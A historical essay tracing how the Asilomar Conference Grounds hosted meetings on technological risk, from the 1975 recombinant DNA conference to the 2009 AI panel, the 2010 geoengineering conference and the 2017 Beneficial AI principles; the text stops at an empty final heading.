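# The Asilomar Conference Grounds as a Meeting Place on the Risks of New Technologies, 1973 to 2026

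## What is Asilomar, and what happened there in 1973 and 1975?

The Asilomar Conference Grounds are a state-owned conference center by the ocean in Pacific Grove, California, at the western tip of the Monterey Peninsula. They are famous for a meeting in February 1975, when about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, agreed on safety conditions for a new kind of genetic experiment. They had voluntarily halted some of these experiments the year before. Organizers of meetings on artificial intelligence, the climate, biotechnology and weapons have since chosen the same site, often citing the biologists' example. Some may have wanted only a quiet place to stay, while others wanted the authority the name had gained or meant to copy the 1975 procedure. Telling these motives apart requires some knowledge of that procedure.

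### The site

The Young Women's Christian Association (YWCA) opened Asilomar in 1913 as a summer camp and conference center. The architect Julia Morgan designed 16 buildings there between 1913 and 1929. A Stanford student, Helen Salisbury, won a competition to name the place by joining the Spanish words *asilo* (refuge) and *mar* (sea). California acquired the grounds in 1956 and still owns them, though a contractor runs the lodging. When the federal government made Asilomar a National Historic Landmark in 1987, it cited the history of the YWCA, of women's recreation, and of nearby Monterey as a resort, but did not cite genetics.

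Scientists met regularly at Asilomar both before and after 1975. A West Coast conference on number theory dates its meetings there from 1969 to 2012, and specialists in nuclear magnetic resonance, a technique for studying molecules with magnetic fields and radio waves, came in 1972. In 1994, researchers who predict the shapes of proteins held the first of their comparative tests there. These were ordinary professional gatherings, and the grounds also host family reunions.

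Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who organized the meetings of 1973 and 1975, first used Asilomar for his department's research talks. According to Berg (2000), in *A Stanford Professor's Career in Biochemistry, Science Politics, and the Biotechnology Industry*, members of the department kept slipping out of the talks to go back to the laboratory or home, so in 1970 or 1971 he moved the talks to Asilomar, where nobody could slip out.

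### Recombinant DNA and the meeting of 1973

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Berg's group did it around 1971 by building artificial "sticky ends". In DNA, the chemical letter A pairs with T. The group added a tail of A's to one molecule and a tail of T's to the other, let the tails pair up, and used enzymes to fill the gaps and seal the joins. Few other laboratories had the enzymes or the skill to do this. In 1972 researchers found that the bacterial enzyme EcoRI leaves sticky ends wherever it cuts, so any two pieces of DNA cut with it will join. Berg recalled that after that, anyone could buy the enzyme and make recombinant DNA.

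Berg's planned experiment had caused alarm before the technique became easy. He was working with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, who was teaching a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, learned of a plan to put SV40 DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022) describes Pollack's fear that the result might cause cancer in people. Pollack telephoned Berg, who consulted other colleagues and postponed this step that autumn. Accounts disagree on how firm the plan was. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that Berg never intended to put his recombinant DNA into bacteria.

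Another, more mundane worry was that biochemists were moving into work with viruses and treating them as chemical reagents. Berg remembered colleagues who drew virus solutions into pipettes by mouth and poured *E. coli* cultures down the drain.

Berg asked Pollack to help arrange a conference on the hazards of tumor viruses, which met at Asilomar from 22 to 24 January 1973. The National Science Foundation and the National Cancer Institute shared the cost. Pollack, Alfred Hellman of the cancer institute and Michael Oxman of the Children's Medical Center in Boston proposed names, and Berg chose about 100 participants, nearly all American. The organizers made no effort to invite the press. The fullest short history of these events is *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research,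 from 1975 to 1981. He is certain that Berg picked the site, and explains that scientists at Stanford had long liked it.

The participants reviewed what was known about viruses and human cancer and found no case of a known virus causing it. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and the available records showed no change in their cancer rates, though a fuller search was still to be done. By Berg's account, much of the discussion concerned hybrids of SV40 and adenovirus, a common respiratory virus. These had arisen by accident in cell cultures, and some could multiply on their own. Francis Black of Yale argued that controlling cancer might be worth five or ten deaths. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure and by then director of Cold Spring Harbor, replied that the dead might be people with no connection to the research. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's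 Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes that the meeting also discussed the possible benefits of using viruses to alter genes.

Hellman, Oxman and Pollack published the proceedings as *Biohazards in Biological Research*. The meeting's practical result was advice to laboratories to use filtered hoods, keep rooms at negative pressure so that air flows in and not out, and take blood samples every six months to show whether workers had caught the viruses they studied. Almost everyone in Berg's laboratory had caught them. The proceedings contain nothing on recombinant DNA experiments. Andrew Lewis, the NIH virologist who had first warned about the hybrids, told Fredrickson that participants went home less worried about cancer. Few people outside the field heard of the meeting.

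### The letter of 1974

Five months later Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, told a conference in New Hampshire that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used EcoRI to join two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Each plasmid carried resistance to a different antibiotic. The listeners voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee on the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. On 17 April 1974 he met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Their report came out in July as an open letter with eleven signatures. Four signers had joined late, including Cohen, who had threatened to write his own letter when he learned that the committee had no plasmid specialist.

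The signers feared that scientists might accidentally create "novel types of infectious DNA elements" (quoted from the letter in *Trust in Science*) with unpredictable properties. They asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop such molecules from spreading. The first was making new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin-forming abilities they lacked. The second was joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The signers asked only for careful thought about experiments that linked ordinary animal DNA to plasmids. They also asked the NIH director to set up an advisory committee that would write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

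The moratorium was therefore partial, and much recombinant DNA work remained open to anyone. A replacement for the moratorium was planned from the start.

### The meeting of February 1975

By September 1974 the organizers had chosen Asilomar again, for 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg (1974) mentioned the site in a letter asking the Cambridge biologist Sydney Brenner to join them, but gave no reason for the choice. He was more concerned to have Europeans help write the recommendations, so that the meeting could claim to be international. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, does not explain the choice either. The organizers probably returned because they knew the site from the department's retreats and the 1973 meeting, but no organizer's statement confirms this.

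The members of the organizing committee were Berg, Brenner, David Baltimore of MIT, Richard Roblin of Harvard and Maxine Singer of the NIH. They invited people who were doing or planning recombinant work, people with special knowledge of the hazards, and people the session chairmen wanted. In their report they counted 155 participants: 83 from US institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. Fredrickson's list has 16 journalists, who all agreed to file no stories until the meeting ended. Three working groups were to bring draft recommendations on bacterial plasmids and phages (viruses that infect bacteria), on animal viruses, and on DNA from animals and other higher organisms. The animal virus group misread the schedule and wrote its draft after dinner the night before the meeting opened.

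The participants met in the chapel. On Monday morning Baltimore told them that if they could not reach a consensus, there was nobody else to turn to. He asked them to spend more time on hazards than on benefits. Technical talks took up most of the rest of the day. They included evidence from two British researchers that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria.

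The quarrels began on Tuesday, when Richard Novick presented a long and cautious report for the plasmid group. Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist, feared that its recommendations would harden into law. Ephraim Anderson, who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection in Britain, asked which members of the panel had ever handled organisms that could cause such an epidemic. They admitted they had too little experience. He also criticized their grammar. Then Watson, who had signed the letter of 1974, called for ending the moratorium without adopting the restrictions Novick's group proposed. Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Berg later suspected that Watson had worked out what the new safety rules would cost Cold Spring Harbor, though he allowed that Watson may have sincerely come to believe the letter was a mistake.

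Brenner asked whether anyone believed the work carried no hazard, then led a session on biological containment, the use of bacteria, plasmids and phages too weakened to survive outside the laboratory. If such organisms worked, an escape would matter far less, and researchers could do more without building expensive containment rooms. The phage specialists stayed up that night and had designed a safer phage on paper by morning. The official program, the National Academy of Sciences' *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), left long gaps between lunch and the late-afternoon sessions, and participants used free hours for unscheduled workshops on safer organisms.

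Andrew Lewis's colleagues in the virus group wanted to resume work under existing cancer institute rules, with some exceptions. Lewis, who was almost alone in disagreeing, wrote a one-page minority report asking the group to wait until safer carriers existed. A day later the whole group signed an amended statement endorsing physical and biological containment together.

On Wednesday the third working group proposed three classes of hazard, with the strictest for "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher inserts random fragments from an animal's whole genome into bacteria. The proposal dismayed people without access to the few high-containment laboratories. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, demanded a public voice in the decision in an open letter, but the letter was not formally discussed.

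Three lawyers spoke that evening. Daniel Singer, Maxine Singer's husband, told the scientists that the public was paying for the research and would have a say in it. Alexander Capron expected regulation of some kind. Roger Dworkin alarmed them most. He explained negligence, strict liability (responsibility for harm even without fault) and compensation for injured workers, and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with final authority over their experiments. Fredrickson thought the lawyers made the participants more determined to agree on something by the next day.

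The organizing committee spent the night writing a provisional statement, and every participant had a copy when the last session opened at 8:30 on Thursday. Berg, who had until noon, hoped to avoid a series of votes, but Brenner forced one by proposing the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." It passed overwhelmingly. Participants then argued over containment levels, and one man shouted that the statement had "prostituted" his working group's report. As the lunch bell rang, Berg called for a show of hands on the whole document. Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. Witnesses counted four or five votes against, and five men can be named: Cohen, Lederberg, Watson, Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky. Despite his complaints, Anderson voted in favor, because he had not had time to consider all the issues.

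So a large majority supported going ahead with precautions. Support for the details is harder to judge, because the participants voted quickly on a text that was still being amended and left the organizers to redraft it afterward.

### How the statement matched precautions to risk

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published the revised text in June 1975 as *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Its two principles are that researchers should make containment part of the design of every experiment, and that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The organizers admitted that the first estimates would be largely intuitive. They wanted standards to be stricter at the beginning and revised as knowledge improved.

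| Level | Main physical precautions | Host bacteria and DNA carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | As above, plus no mouth pipetting, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Existing ones, until safer ones become available |
| Moderate | As above, plus gloves, filtered vacuum lines, negative air pressure | Only ones with an appreciably impaired ability to multiply outside the laboratory |
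| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste | Only rigorously tested ones whose growth researchers can confine to the laboratory |

The statement calls for a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host when a researcher splices unidentified fragments of monkey DNA into plasmids and grows them in *E. coli*. The genomes of warm-blooded animals may include dormant viruses able to infect people, and those of primates are the most suspect. After the researcher has fully characterized a fragment, existing carriers are acceptable in the same laboratory, and if safer carriers exist, a low-risk laboratory is enough. The same experiment with DNA from a toad, a cold-blooded animal, needs only a low-risk laboratory from the start, with the safest host available, unless the animal makes a dangerous product such as a toxin.

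Some experiments fell outside the scale. Berg and colleagues asked scientists not to clone DNA from highly pathogenic organisms or DNA containing toxin genes, and not to grow more than ten liters of any culture whose recombinant DNA could make harmful products. The moratorium continued for these experiments after it ended for most work.

The provisional statement was only advice until 28 February, the day after the vote, when the NIH advisory committee requested in the 1974 letter met for the first time and adopted it as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The committee's full guidelines followed in 1976, with the report of Novick's group as a template. They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, ranging from standard microbiological practice to air locks and showers. They also graded the host bacteria from EK1, the ordinary K-12 strain, to EK3. EK2 required a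 strain so weakened that about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 also required feeding tests on animals to confirm the strain's safety. Every class of experiment received a grade on each scale.

### What later organizers could copy

The first feature is that scientists halted the research before the meeting. The halt was voluntary, yet according to the National Library of Medicine scientists observed it universally. It also gave the participants a practical reason to agree, because many of them wanted to get back to work. Berg argued afterward that the delay did little harm to science, and that by raising the danger before their critics did, the biologists had weakened their attacks.

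The meeting was a closed gathering of experts, and Berg approved the final guest list. Nobody attended as an organization's official delegate, a choice that the historian Sheldon Krimsky later counted among the meeting's limitations as a way of making policy. Reporters did sit through all of it, however. The participants let them record the sessions for their own use but not for broadcast, and the coverage was mostly respectful.

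The organizers also drafted a statement before the last session so that the participants had something definite to amend and vote on. It specified which precautions a given experiment required.

The last feature is the hardest to reproduce. The NIH paid for the great majority of recombinant DNA research in the United States and could withdraw its money from anyone who ignored the rules. Legislators proposed various legal controls during the 1970s, but according to the Library, none became federal, state or local law. The biologists could regulate themselves largely because the NIH funded most of them and had a committee ready to act the day after they voted.

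## Why did AI researchers and climate scientists meet there in 2009 and 2010?

In February 2009 a small group of artificial intelligence researchers met at Asilomar to discuss the direction of their field. In March 2010 a much larger and more mixed group met there to discuss experiments on the climate. The organizers of both meetings cited the biologists who had met there in 1975. The AI researchers shared the biologists' wish to act responsibly in public, but they chose Asilomar mainly because they liked the place. The climate organizers wanted to agree on rules for risky research, as the biologists had done.

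### The AAAI panel

Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in 2008 and 2009. He commissioned a one-year study of the field's long-term effects on society and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Horvitz recalled asking the panelists to look for potential "rough edges" and to consider whether acting early would help.

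AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, who worked on self-driving cars. They split into three groups to consider speculative long-term outcomes, nearer-term problems, and legal and ethical questions. After several months of email and telephone calls, they met at Asilomar. A photograph dated 21–22 February 2009 shows 19 of them there. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, remarked that nobody from machine ethics, the study of how to build moral constraints into machines, had taken part.

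Horvitz and Selman, the panel's chairs, wrote in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), that they chose the site mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". Its symbolism was a secondary reason. They shared the biologists' general goal of social responsibility and hoped to write a report as crisp and readable as the one of 1975, but "the symbolism stops there". The biologists had met during a moratorium, with their technique spreading fast, while AI was making steady progress that its own researchers often found disappointing. Some panelists thought the sense of urgency came from outside the field, and the chairs cited a book and a forthcoming film about the "singularity", a predicted moment when machine intelligence transforms the world.

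In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of undated slides from about five years later, Selman put the connection more strongly, describing the gathering as "modeled after" the 1975 meeting. The interim report is the better source because the chairs wrote it within six months of the gathering and explained what they had borrowed. The panelists had not halted any research and had no rules to write.

### What the panel concluded

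Horvitz and Selman published the interim report in August 2009. The panelists had reviewed earlier writing on an intelligence explosion, in which computers would begin designing computers more intelligent than themselves. The chairs reported "overall skepticism" about this, a coming singularity, and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The long-term group wanted to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely, explain why scientists felt comfortable, and turn attention to shorter-term problems. Press coverage had already begun to give the opposite impression, with a July story about the panel in *The New York Times* headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

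The panelists did want more research, including on possibilities they doubted. They agreed that it would be valuable to find better ways to understand and verify the range of behaviors of complex systems, to help reduce surprises. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a classification of the forms it might take, to help researchers judge how likely each was.

They recommended nearer-term work on privacy, on systems that can explain their reasoning, and on smooth handovers between automated and human control. They worried that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that learned about its victims over long periods. The chairs knew of no such case, but wanted defensive research to begin before one appeared. The legal and ethical group discussed who would be liable when an autonomous system caused unforeseen damage, and how people might respond to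 machines that appear to care about them. It wanted to bring in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars.

One outside reader fairly complained of finding nothing the panel had published to justify its reassurance. Horvitz and Selman wrote that scientists should share the rationale for their comfort, but they did not give it. Panelists who thought nobody had properly defined an intelligence explosion were also not in a strong position to call it improbable. In the chairs' defense, they issued this short summary before the final report, and the slow progress they described was some reason for reassurance.

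That reason did not last long. According to Selman's slides, the mood in 2009 was that developments in AI needed careful study but no urgent action, and that warnings from outside the field were alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, Selman wrote, "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds. The main cause was that machines were finally starting to see and hear, so decades of work on reasoning and planning could draw on real perceptions of the world. Much of this progress came from neural networks, which many researchers had abandoned. The core ideas behind the new systems dated from the mid-1980s but had needed far more data and computing power, and Selman noted that the field had not predicted the advance.

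Even so, Selman doubted that AI researchers could do what the biologists had done. Recombinant DNA experiments posed immediate risks to researchers and the public, and containment and a ban on certain experiments did much to reduce them. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but the underlying techniques, which are also used in driverless cars and trading systems, would be much harder to restrict. Selman thought it more promising to build safeguards into the systems themselves, such as provable limits on their behavior or separate AI modules to monitor them.

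The panel's most durable result was the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. Horvitz had come to think that the panel's questions were too many for a single meeting, and early in 2014 he proposed a century-long program to Stanford University, which accepted in June. Under the plan, a standing committee recruits a new panel every five years, and each panel spends a year assessing how AI is affecting people and society. Horvitz's list of suggested topics includes loss of control of AI. He wanted researchers to address public fears even if they proved unwarranted, either by showing that the feared outcomes could not happen or by finding ways to prevent them. He also expected that delays in putting useful AI to work would continue to do more harm than the dangers some people had raised.

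### Why climate scientists wanted rules

Geoengineering covers two kinds of proposal. One is to remove carbon dioxide from the air, for example with machines that absorb it or by adding iron to the ocean to feed plankton. The other is to reflect a little sunlight back into space, which would be faster and cheaper but would leave the carbon dioxide in the air. According to Science News' *Engineering a cooler Earth*, scientists estimated that blocking 2 percent of sunlight would cool the planet by about 2 degrees Celsius, and that spraying enough sulfur into the stratosphere to do this would cost about $10 billion a year. Blocking sunlight this way could weaken the summer monsoons of Asia and Africa, on which two billion people depend for food. One study estimated that rainfall could drop by up to 15 percent.

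By 2010 some researchers wanted to try these ideas outdoors. David Keith, a physicist at the University of Calgary, had calculated with colleagues that a converted spy plane could spray a ton of sulfur for less than $10 million. A ton was less than a millionth of the amount needed to alter the climate, and the flight would test only the spraying and perhaps some chemistry. No international authority had the job of deciding whether Keith could do it. A larger worry was that a government or a very rich person could afford to do far more alone.

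Margaret Leinen's Climate Response Fund, a nonprofit founded in 2009, organized a conference on these questions at Asilomar from 22 to 26 March 2010. Michael MacCracken of the Climate Institute in Washington chaired the scientific committee, which set the agenda. OCB (2017) preserves part of the invitation letter, in which the organizers promised to propose strategies for reducing the risks of experiments. They wanted voluntary guidelines because no major treaty or law clearly covered the subject.

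The organizers of the climate conference openly invoked the 1975 meeting. Leinen (2011), in *The Asilomar International Conference on Climate Intervention Technologies*, wrote that the conference "consciously drew on" the biologists' example, and Paul Berg served as honorary chair. Slate's *Should geoengineering tests be governed by the principles of medical ethics?* (2010) reported that the planners called it "Asilomar II" and had chosen the site to evoke the earlier meeting. The organizers said in a press release, the Climate Response Fund's *Unprecedented International Conference Focuses on Social and Ecological Ramifications of Climate Intervention*, that many participants preferred "Asilomar 2.0" and were already talking about a 2.1.

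More than 175 people came from at least 15 countries. Besides climate scientists and engineers, they included historians, philosophers, economists, treaty lawyers, members of environmental groups, business people and many journalists. Leinen said that the committee had also invited people who had spoken against geoengineering. The organizers tried to control the coverage, as Berg's committee had. According to KQED's *Concerns Abound as Geoengineering Conference Opens* (2010), they banned daily reporting and told journalists not to quote speakers without permission. They feared that arguments would break out online before the participants had heard all sides.

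### The objections

On 4 March, before the conference began, the ETC Group, which campaigns on the social effects of new technologies, sent Leinen and MacCracken an open letter titled *SIGN ON! Open Letter Opposing Asilomar Geoengineering Conference*. Groups in El Salvador, Japan, Bangladesh, the Philippines and elsewhere had signed it. The signers objected that a privately organized meeting was trying to settle the conditions for experiments. They thought the world's nations and peoples should first decide whether geoengineering was acceptable at all, technically, legally, socially, environmentally and economically. Diana Bronson of the ETC Group later called the conference "the wrong conversation, with the wrong people, at the wrong time" and asked for a forum more like the United Nations, where the people most affected could speak.

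Leinen replied that the conference was meant to start bringing in more voices, and denied that technologists had met in a closed room to write rules for governing themselves. Her reply only partly answers the ETC Group. The 2010 conference was more open than the one in 1975 because its program included philosophers and environmentalists, but the organizers still chose the guests and began with how to do the research, setting aside whether to do it.

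The biologists had faced similar demands and mostly set them aside. RIFS (2017), a research institute in Potsdam, noted that early concerns about genetic engineering had included its social, political and ethical implications, and that participants in the debate actively narrowed them over time. In the climate debate, the wider concerns stayed central. Schäfer and Low (2014) therefore concluded in *Asilomar moments* that even a small field test with negligible physical effects needs extra governance, because people object to it for reasons that have little to do with that particular test.

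A more personal dispute concerned the sponsor, Leinen's fund. Leinen and her son, Dan Whaley, had worked with Climos, a San Francisco company interested in fertilizing the ocean with iron. Four days before the meeting opened, the climate scientist Ken Caldeira of the Carnegie Institution explained on a geoengineering mailing list why he would not attend. In *Joe Romm post and comment on attending the Asilomar meeting*, Caldeira (2010) feared that the fund would use attendees' reputations to raise money for field tests, and perhaps pass some of it to companies like Climos. He asked for a clear statement that the fund would do neither. He did not object to the scientific committee or the planned sessions.

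The fund's board announced the next day that it would never pay for field experiments. Keith, who had also been uneasy, said the board had settled his doubts, and he attended the conference. Caldeira pointed out that the board had not answered his question about companies, but he no longer thought this mattered if the fund was staying out of field tests. MacCracken had earlier told prospective participants that the conference's money would come from governments and philanthropies with no stake in the outcome. The eventual funders were the Australian state of Victoria and private donors and foundations.

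He also explained why he had been so suspicious. At international negotiations on ocean fertilization, he had the impression that Leinen and Whaley were trying to keep a loophole open for companies to profit from nominally scientific experiments. Whaley rejected this, saying that they had taken part honestly, that he wanted proper regulation because the field could not advance without it, and that carbon markets paid for climate projects worldwide. Caldeira wished Leinen luck and apologized for any pain he had caused, though he still thought established bodies such as Britain's Royal Society were better placed to develop the rules.

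The philosopher Martin Bunzl also stayed away, because he thought five days was too long for the topic. Braden Allenby, an engineering professor at Arizona State University, did not attend because he thought the meeting was premature.

### Whose consent?

The discussions showed that the problem was much harder than the one Berg's committee had faced. David Winickoff of Berkeley and David Morrow of the University of Chicago proposed starting from the Belmont Report of 1979, the basis of American rules for medical research on people. Those rules require researchers to obtain informed consent, weigh risks against benefits beforehand, and make sure that the people who bear the risks can share in the benefits.

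Each requirement was hard to meet. A drug trial has identifiable subjects, but haze in the stratosphere could affect anyone on Earth. Many participants thought it naive to require every nation to agree to a test so soon after global talks on emissions had failed. A council of about 15 powerful countries would be more workable but undemocratic. Researchers also could not weigh risks and benefits properly while climate modelers disagreed about what would happen to rainfall. One scientist shouted during a presentation that people in developing countries would "eat the risk" of the trials.

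The molecular biologists had avoided most of this through containment. If an organism could not survive outside the laboratory, nobody outside had to consent to it. Researchers testing sulfur in the stratosphere can avoid the need for consent only by keeping the test very small, and they can learn little about effects on the monsoon from a test that small.

### The statement and the five principles

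On Friday morning the committee presented a draft news release, and participants lined up at the microphone for more than an hour to object to its wording and intention. KQED's *Geoengineering* reported that the committee withdrew, came back an hour later with a new version, and met further objections. The committee therefore issued the text in its own name, though it invited participants to add their signatures. Berg had faced a similar situation in 1975 and ended it with a show of hands, which gave his committee a mandate that MacCracken's did not get. Leinen later described the 2010 text as a consensus statement on behalf of the participants, which seems to overstate their agreement.

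In the statement, the committee expressed deep concern that humanity was failing to cut its emissions, and said that cutting them should remain the primary strategy. It said that nobody yet knew enough about the risks and effectiveness of geoengineering to judge whether to use it, so further research was essential. It also said that governments and civil society had to join the discussion.

The committee's full report followed in November. KQED's *Geoengineering Report* (2010) describes a 40-page document whose authors thought geoengineering might serve as a "bridging strategy" until emissions fell, if research showed it to be safe and effective. They recommended five principles, which Leinen printed in full:

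1. The main purpose of the research must be the collective benefit of humankind and the environment.
2. Governments must decide who oversees large-scale research and who pays if it does damage, and create new bodies where necessary.
3. Researchers should work openly and cooperatively, and assess the risks of any activity that could significantly affect the environment. They should also count the cost of the knowledge they would lose by not doing the experiment.
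4. Independent experts should assess progress repeatedly.
5. The public must have a part in planning and oversight, and decisions should take account of other countries and future generations.

Leinen acknowledged that the committee built on principles from a group at Oxford University. Steve Rayner had presented those principles to the British Parliament shortly before. According to the Oxford Martin School, participants at Asilomar generally endorsed the Oxford principles also.

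The five principles are sensible, but scientists could not use them to look up what a particular experiment required, as biologists had done with the 1975 statement. The committee did not define a "significant" effect on the environment, so Keith could not tell from the principles whether his ton of sulfur needed approval.

### What became of the principles

No funder or government appears to have adopted the Asilomar principles as rules. UCAR's *Getting serious about geoengineering* (November 2010) reported that several governments had asked for updates and that the Royal Society planned to use the principles in its own study of how to govern sunlight reflection. That study's first report made no prescriptive recommendations. The British government endorsed a parliamentary report that supported a different set, the Oxford principles. In May 2011, Leinen wrote that funders and governments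 still had to decide whether they could work with the committee's proposals.

The AAAI panel did not have this difficulty because it had proposed nothing for anyone to adopt. Its members came from one profession and asked mainly for more research, which they and their colleagues could do. The climate conference included far more of the people with an interest in the matter, which made it harder to agree on a text. It also had no equivalent of the National Institutes of Health, which had given force to the biologists' advice through its grants. Geoengineering had hardly any public funding to which an agency could attach conditions, and the Royal Society was still asking the British government for funding.

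Within weeks of the climate meeting, a newspaper reported that a San Francisco group, the Silver Lining Project, planned to use ten ships to brighten clouds over 10,000 square kilometers of ocean, and that the scientists involved did not intend to wait for international rules. Caldeira disputed the report's account of the funding and told KQED that private groups should not run field tests until appropriate governance was in place. Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, pointed out that there were no agreed restrictions defining what was safe.

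Meanwhile, governments were acting through treaties. In 2008 the parties to the London Convention and its Protocol, which protect the sea from dumping, had agreed to allow ocean fertilization only for legitimate research, and in October 2010 they issued a framework for judging which research qualified. The same month, countries in the Convention on Biological Diversity, meeting in Japan, agreed to a moratorium that the ETC Group (2011) described as covering all geoengineering technologies. The moratorium was voluntary, and the United States had not ratified the convention. Still, the convention was much closer to the kind of forum the ETC Group had asked for, and its members agreed to the moratorium before MacCracken's committee had published its report.

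There was still no agreement on how to govern the research itself. Legal Planet's *Climate engineering new proposals for governance of research* (2013) found that advisory bodies had not been able to settle the key details, while a few tiny and nearly riskless projects went ahead through gaps in the law. At a conference in 2014, researchers were still debating new draft declarations, including one named after Berlin.

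## What have AI safety researchers used Asilomar for since 2017?

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technologies, gathered AI researchers at Asilomar and produced 23 principles named after the site. Since at least 2022 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), at the University of California, Berkeley, has held workshops there on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. CHAI's workshops end without a public declaration.

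### The Beneficial AI conference

*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) calls the conference a sequel to one that the Future of Life Institute organized in Puerto Rico in 2015. According to the institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the Puerto Rico meeting led to open letters on beneficial AI and on autonomous weapons, which tens of thousands of people supported.

The institute also funded research, and its grant recipients presented their work at Asilomar on 4 and 5 January, just before the main event. Several worked on value learning, the problem of conveying complicated human values to a machine. *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI* (Krakovna, 2017) summarizes some of their approaches. Stuart Russell, who directs CHAI, proposed that people teach a system by demonstration and let it work out what they want. Owain Evans pointed out that people often act inconsistently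 or choose badly, so the system also has to allow for human biases. In another session, panelists debated whether machines that improve themselves would advance quickly, slowly or not at all. In 2009, the AAAI panel had doubted that self-improvement would lead to an intelligence explosion. Its two chairs, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, helped organize the 2017 conference.

More than 100 people attended the main conference, which ran from the evening of 5 January to midday on 8 January. They included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who was also a sponsor. The economist Jeffrey Sachs, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union came from outside the field. The program began with jobs and the economy, moved on to human-level AI and superintelligence (AI far more capable than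 people), and ended with law and ethics.

The blogger Scott Alexander thought this order was shrewd. In *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), he joked that guests could tell their friends they had come to hear about unemployment and just happened to be in the area when Musk spoke about superintelligence. In one well-received talk, on "breaking the taboo" around safety research, the speaker described a postdoctoral researcher who hid his interest in the subject from his professor, then learned that the professor was secretly studying it too. Alexander thought the conference did a great job of convincing participants that everyone valued this research, whether or not that was true.

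The organizers asked for discretion under what they called a "FrieNDA", a pun on NDA (nondisclosure agreement). They posted talks only with the speaker's approval, which most speakers seem to have given, and discouraged participants from reporting who had said what. Berg's committee was more open in 1975, when journalists sat through every session and could write about them afterward.

The institute's conference page, newsletter and account of the drafting do not mention the 1975 meeting or explain the choice of site. Horvitz and Selman knew the history, having discussed its symbolism in their 2009 report. The first reader to comment on Alexander's post brought up the biologists, complained that their restrictions had delayed science for little benefit, and was glad that the AI researchers had only exchanged ideas. The institute may have wanted the association, and naming the principles after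 the place created some, but it did not claim to follow the biologists' procedure.

### How participants agreed on the principles

The organizers read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage the technology. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they then looked for overlaps and reduced the list to a set of principles. Before the conference, they surveyed the participants and significantly revised the set based on the suggested changes and additions.

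At Asilomar, small groups discussed the revised set of principles. They added several, improved others, and wrote competing versions of some. The organizers then surveyed all the participants on every version and kept only the principles that at least 90 percent supported, which left 23.

Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that some people at a lunch session rolled their eyes while others became very emotionally invested. His own table, moderated by a Harvard professor, reasoned its way to agreement, but he heard that other tables "did everything short of come to blows". He found this funny because he considered most of the principles "generic platitudes".

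The 90 percent rule applied to each principle separately. If a tenth of the participants had rejected each one, participants would have rejected an average of 2.3 of the 23 principles. The rule ensured wide support for each principle but did not show that anyone agreed with all of them. In 1975, by contrast, Berg had asked for a single show of hands on the entire statement.

The institute's account does not quote any drafts, so readers cannot trace how a principle's wording changed. The final text of one principle, Capability Caution, won support from people who disagreed about what it implied. It reads, "There being no consensus, we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits" on what AI will be able to do. Dan Weld of the University of Washington signed because he opposed unjustified assumptions of any kind. He disliked the hint that superhuman AI might arrive soon, which he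 thought distracted people from job losses and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville also signed, but took the principle as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible and to prepare for that.

### What the principles say

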